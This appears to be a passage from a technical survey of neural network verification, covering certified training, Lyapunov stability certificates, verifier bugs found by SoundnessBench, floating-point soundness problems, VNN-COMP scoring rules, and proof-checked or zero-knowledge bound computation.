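Training uses only the ordinary loss for the first 50 epochs, then adds penalties for voltages and currents. After epoch 300, it also adds penalties for the generator limits. By then the bounds on voltage and current are tighter, which also tightens the bounds on their products.

After training, Giraud and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN to find upper bounds on the worst violations. The table compares these bounds with the largest violations on 5,000 test samples for the 793-bus grid. The values are in per-unit, meaning relative to a reference value, so a voltage violation of 0.35 is 35% of the nominal level.

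| Quantity | Largest in tests, ordinary training | Largest in tests, certified training | Proven limit, ordinary training | Proven limit, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator active power | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | 0.39 | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |
| Bus voltage | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

Certified training lowered the proven limits by a factor of 150 to 820, but the largest violations on test data did not improve. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the network easier to bound. The worst violations may also have shrunk, since 5,000 samples could easily miss them. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

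The remaining limits are high for practical use. Operators can clamp generator settings to their permitted range, but they cannot clamp voltages and line flows throughout the grid. However, certified training reduced the proven line-flow violation to zero on the smallest grid, which has 57 buses.

### Controllers with stability certificates

Training can produce both a controller and a proof that it is stable. The proof usually relies on a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to each state of the system. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V also decreases at every step, the system approaches the target.

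Let π be the controller and let f(x, π(x)) be the state that follows x. Li and colleagues write the decrease condition as

F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) > 0,

which has the same form as any other specification. The controller, the function V and the model of the system form a single computation graph, so a verifier can bound F over a box of states. If the lower bound is negative, its gradient shows how to change the weights of both π and V.

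Training V matters because even a good controller can fail the condition with the wrong V. Suppose a controlled system moves from (a, b) to (2b, 0), so it reaches zero within two steps from any state. With V = |a| + |b|, the move from (0, 1) to (2, 0) raises V from 1 to 2, and the proof fails. With V = |a| + 3|b|, the same move lowers V from 3 to 2. V also decreases from every other non-zero state, so the same controller has a valid certificate.

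F is exactly zero at the target, so no verifier can prove F > 0 there. Verification therefore uses a small tolerance or leaves out a region around the target.

Developers can also search for states that violate the condition, add these counterexamples to the training data and repeat. Certified training instead uses bounds that cover all the states in each box. CT-BaB, a 2024 method, combines certified training with branch and bound. It splits the most difficult boxes during training, which gives tighter bounds and more useful gradients.

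The alpha-beta-CROWN team used CT-BaB to train the controller and Lyapunov function V for VNN-COMP's controller stability benchmark. The controller flies a drone in two dimensions, and a small ReLU network models the drone's physics. Each problem requires a proof over a ring of states where V lies between two values, which excludes the target. The system has only six inputs, so a verifier can split the state space directly, as it does for the aircraft collision networks.

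Another VNN-COMP benchmark, cersyve, includes safety certificates from before and after additional training meant to make them valid. According to Ladner and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN proved six of the 12 problems and found counterexamples for the other six. The even split suggests that the additional training turned invalid certificates into valid ones, although the published totals do not show which networks passed.

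## Rounding errors, software bugs and checked proofs

A verifier is a computer program, and it can report a false proof even if the method it uses is sound. A reported proof is only reliable if three claims hold:

- The mathematical rule is sound. For a ReLU, this means that the two lines really do enclose the function between l and u.
- The program implements the rule correctly for every type of layer it accepts.
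- The arithmetic respects the rule, even though computers round most results.

Pen-and-paper proofs, such as the one for DeepPoly's ReLU lines, cover only the first claim.

### Bugs in verifiers

Bugs in verifiers are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult problems. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof is accepted. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, report that in the 2023 competition the verifier Marabou claimed proofs for an entire vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later found these proofs unsound.

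SoundnessBench tests verifiers on problems with known answers. It has 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find. Any reported proof on these problems is false because a counterexample exists. Of the four verifiers tested, alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs.

Alpha-beta-CROWN reported ten false proofs when it split neurons and seven when it split the input. All of them involved average pooling, which replaces each small window of values by its mean. The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, which treated the stride as equal to the window size and computed wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. NeuralSAT uses the same library and failed on the same networks. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's 29 false proofs were on tanh and transformer networks, and their cause is still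 unknown.

No verifier produced a false proof on the fully connected ReLU networks or on the convolutional ones without pooling, which is some reassurance about the most heavily used code. But the pooling bug shows that agreement between two tools is weak evidence that a result is correct if both get their bounds from the same library.

The 2025 competition also included SoundnessBench problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A simpler test is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every value lies within its computed bounds. The verifier ACT includes such a check, which can expose a bug but can't rule one out.

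### How rounding can produce a false proof

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the 32-bit format. The effect is easier to see with three.

Take a network with three inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose every neuron is stable, so the backward pass gives the exact function

F(x) = 100x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.4x₃ + 100 + 0.3,

where the two constants come from the biases of different layers. F is lowest when all three inputs are −1, and its value there is

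−100 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 100 + 0.3 = −0.5.

The specification F(x) > 0 is therefore false. If a program adds these numbers from left to right and rounds each result to three significant digits, the first sum, −100.4, becomes −100, and the second 0.4 is lost in the same way. Adding 100 gives 0, and adding 0.3 gives a lower bound of 0.3, so the program reports that the specification is proved.

If the program always rounds down instead, the running total goes from −100 to −101, −102, −2 and finally −1.7. This bound is lower than necessary but sound.

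The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the number formats computers use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Rounding is most likely to change a verdict when the bound is close to zero or when large terms cancel.

### How DeepPoly handles rounding

In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues point out that Reluplex and Fast-Lin are unsound under floating-point arithmetic. DeepPoly avoids this by storing each coefficient as a small interval that is certain to contain the exact value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation. With three digits, for example, a slope of 2/3 becomes the interval from 0.666 to 0.667.

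This complicates the backward pass, which uses the sign of each coefficient to choose a line. If the interval is entirely positive or entirely negative, DeepPoly proceeds as usual. If it contains zero, DeepPoly replaces the term with its lowest possible value. For a coefficient between −0.001 and 0.001 and a neuron between −1 and 3, that value is −0.003.

Rounding can also make a linear bound on sigmoid or tanh cross the curve, which happens often when the perturbation is small. DeepPoly detects these cases and uses the constants g(l) and g(u) as bounds instead.

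*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* states that Luna computes its bounds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, like other leading tools, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error. Luna uses the Torch library for matrix products, and Torch's standard routines round to the nearest floating-point number. Following DeepPoly's approach would mean storing two numbers for every coefficient and controlling the rounding inside each routine, which would lose much of Torch's speed. Alpha-beta-CROWN can run in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes the errors far smaller but does not bound them.

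### The network that actually runs

Even if a verifier of this kind made no rounding errors, it would prove a property only of the network as computed with real numbers. The deployed network also rounds, and its result can depend on the order of operations. In the example above, adding −100 and 100 first gives the correct −0.5 instead of 0.3. The order can change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

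In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard warned that rounding in either the verifier or the network can invalidate a guarantee. Szász and colleagues later tested eight verifiers, including DeepPoly and beta-CROWN, on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. All eight certified some networks that could misbehave once deployed. DeepPoly's careful rounding did not prevent this, because its bounds are guaranteed to contain only the exact result, not every result a real machine might compute.

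Szász and colleagues also prove that the bounds from interval arithmetic contain the deployed network's output if they are computed with the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the network. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, a verifier would have to find the worst possible order, which they suspect is NP-hard.

Because these networks were adversarial, the experiments don't show how often rounding causes wrong verdicts on ordinary ones. The risk is greatest for someone verifying a network from an untrusted supplier.

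### Counterexample tolerance in VNN-COMP 2026

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. When two tools disagree, the competition organisers check the counterexample, and if it is valid, the tool that reported a proof loses points.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by up to a small, fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem. Suppose F(x) = 1.00005 − x, with x between 0 and 1. F is always positive, so a proof that F is positive is correct. But if the organisers accept inputs up to 1.0001, then x = 1.0001 gives F = −0.00005 and counts as a counterexample, so two contradictory answers would both be correct.

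In 2026 the organisers therefore allowed no tolerance on the input. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and checked the output:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and overrules any reported proof.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but does not overrule a proof.
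- Otherwise the counterexample is incorrect.

The middle category protects tools that find a real counterexample very close to the boundary, where the organisers' program may compute a slightly different output. It can also reward a wrong answer. In the example, a tool that reports x = 1, where F = 0.00005, would earn full points even though the property is true. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference program also rounds.

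### Automated proofs that the rules are sound

In 2025, Singh, Sarita and colleagues automated soundness proofs for bounding rules with a tool called ProveSound. The user writes the rule in the ConstraintFlow language, where all of DeepPoly's rules for affine and ReLU layers take about 20 lines. ProveSound then uses an SMT solver, a program that solves logical formulas involving arithmetic, to search for values that satisfy the bounds on a neuron's inputs but violate the bounds on its output. If no such values exist, the rule is sound. For a ReLU rule with the unsound lower slope of 1.2, the solver could return z = 1.

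Covering every possible network at once is difficult. Even a network with 10,000 neurons has about 100 million possible connections, far too many for a solver. ProveSound instead analyzes a small symbolic network that represents any part of a real network to which the rule could apply.

The backward pass can cross any number of layers, so the specification requires that the current expression never exceed the value of the neuron it bounds throughout the pass. If this is true at the start and each substitution preserves it, it stays true however deep the network is.

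One proof per rule is enough, so ProveSound adds nothing to the time needed to verify a network. The result applies to networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters in each. But it covers only the mathematics, so users still have to trust the SMT solver, the arithmetic, and the code of libraries such as auto_LiRPA and ERAN. ProveSound would not have caught the average-pooling bug, because the affine rule was correct and the mistake was in the code that applied it.

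### Checking bounds in Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant whose small core, the kernel, checks every proof. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to define neural networks, run them and compute bounds on them. All three tasks use the same definition of the network. This avoids a common source of error, since most verifiers work on an exported copy that may differ from the original.

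TorchLean includes IBP, which its developers proved sound in Lean, and versions of CROWN. It can also check bounds from an outside program, which supplies the hidden bounds, the lines, the slopes and any split constraints. Lean repeats the calculation and accepts the result only if it matches. Alpha-CROWN is well suited to this because Lean only has to check the bound for the final slopes, without repeating or trusting the search that found them.

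On 30 problems with fully connected MNIST networks, TorchLean's own IBP proved none and its CROWN proved six in 23 seconds. Adding slope optimisation did not raise that number. An alpha-CROWN program outside Lean found good enough bounds for 13 in about 8 seconds, but George and colleagues trust such results only once Lean has checked them. TorchLean does not yet have the full slope optimisation or branch and bound of alpha-beta-CROWN.

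The test used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic the kernel cannot check, so users must trust it much as they would in an ordinary verifier. They must also trust the Python script that converts the network and the property into a format Lean can read.

TorchLean offers a precise model of 32-bit arithmetic, with proofs about how it rounds, but the model is extremely slow. One short search for violations of a controller's stability condition took 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in Python. For now, the strictest form of checking is practical only for very small calculations.

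### Proving a CROWN result without revealing the weights

A company may want to prove that its network is robust without publishing the weights. A zero-knowledge proof makes this possible, because it convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, apply this idea to CROWN in a system called PANDA, which works as follows:

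1. The owner converts the weights to integers, a step called quantisation, and runs CROWN on them.
2. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights and all intermediate results. This hides the values but prevents the owner from changing them later.
3. The owner produces a proof that every matrix product, bounding line and rounding step follows the rules.
4. Anyone can check the proof.

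For an unstable ReLU, the proof shows that the upper line passes through both endpoints and that the lower slope is 0 or 1. Allowing any slope between 0 and 1 would extend the method to alpha-CROWN. For sigmoid and tanh, it is enough to compare the line with the curve at the two ends of the interval and at the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line.

The table shows average times on one processor core for MNIST networks. The largest have 2.9 million parameters.

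| Network | CROWN alone | Producing the proof | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons per hidden layer, ReLU | 0.00013 s | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| 3 layers, 1,024 per hidden layer, ReLU | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 4 layers, 1,024 per hidden layer, ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| 4 layers, 1,024 per hidden layer, tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

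An earlier system, FairProof, could handle only about 100 parameters because it enumerated the on/off patterns of the neurons. PANDA's running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. The times in the table are for versions of the cryptographic protocols that do not hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect hiding them to slow proof generation by a small constant factor. The network's architecture is public in either case.

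PANDA guards against bugs and cheating in the CROWN run, since an incorrect step would fail the check. Users still have to trust the cryptography, and they need separate evidence that the company runs the network it committed to.

The largest gap is quantisation. PANDA proves that the owner rounded as the protocol requires, but not that the result holds for the original network. In the experiments, PANDA certified every case it was given, but ordinary CROWN had already certified them all. The tests therefore show that quantisation rarely loses a valid proof, but they could not show whether it ever creates a false one.

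Azkaban, another system from 2026, closes this gap for DeepZ by using interval arithmetic to account for quantisation. Zhong and colleagues report that Azkaban takes longer to produce proofs and its proofs are much larger. They suggest that PANDA could use the same technique.
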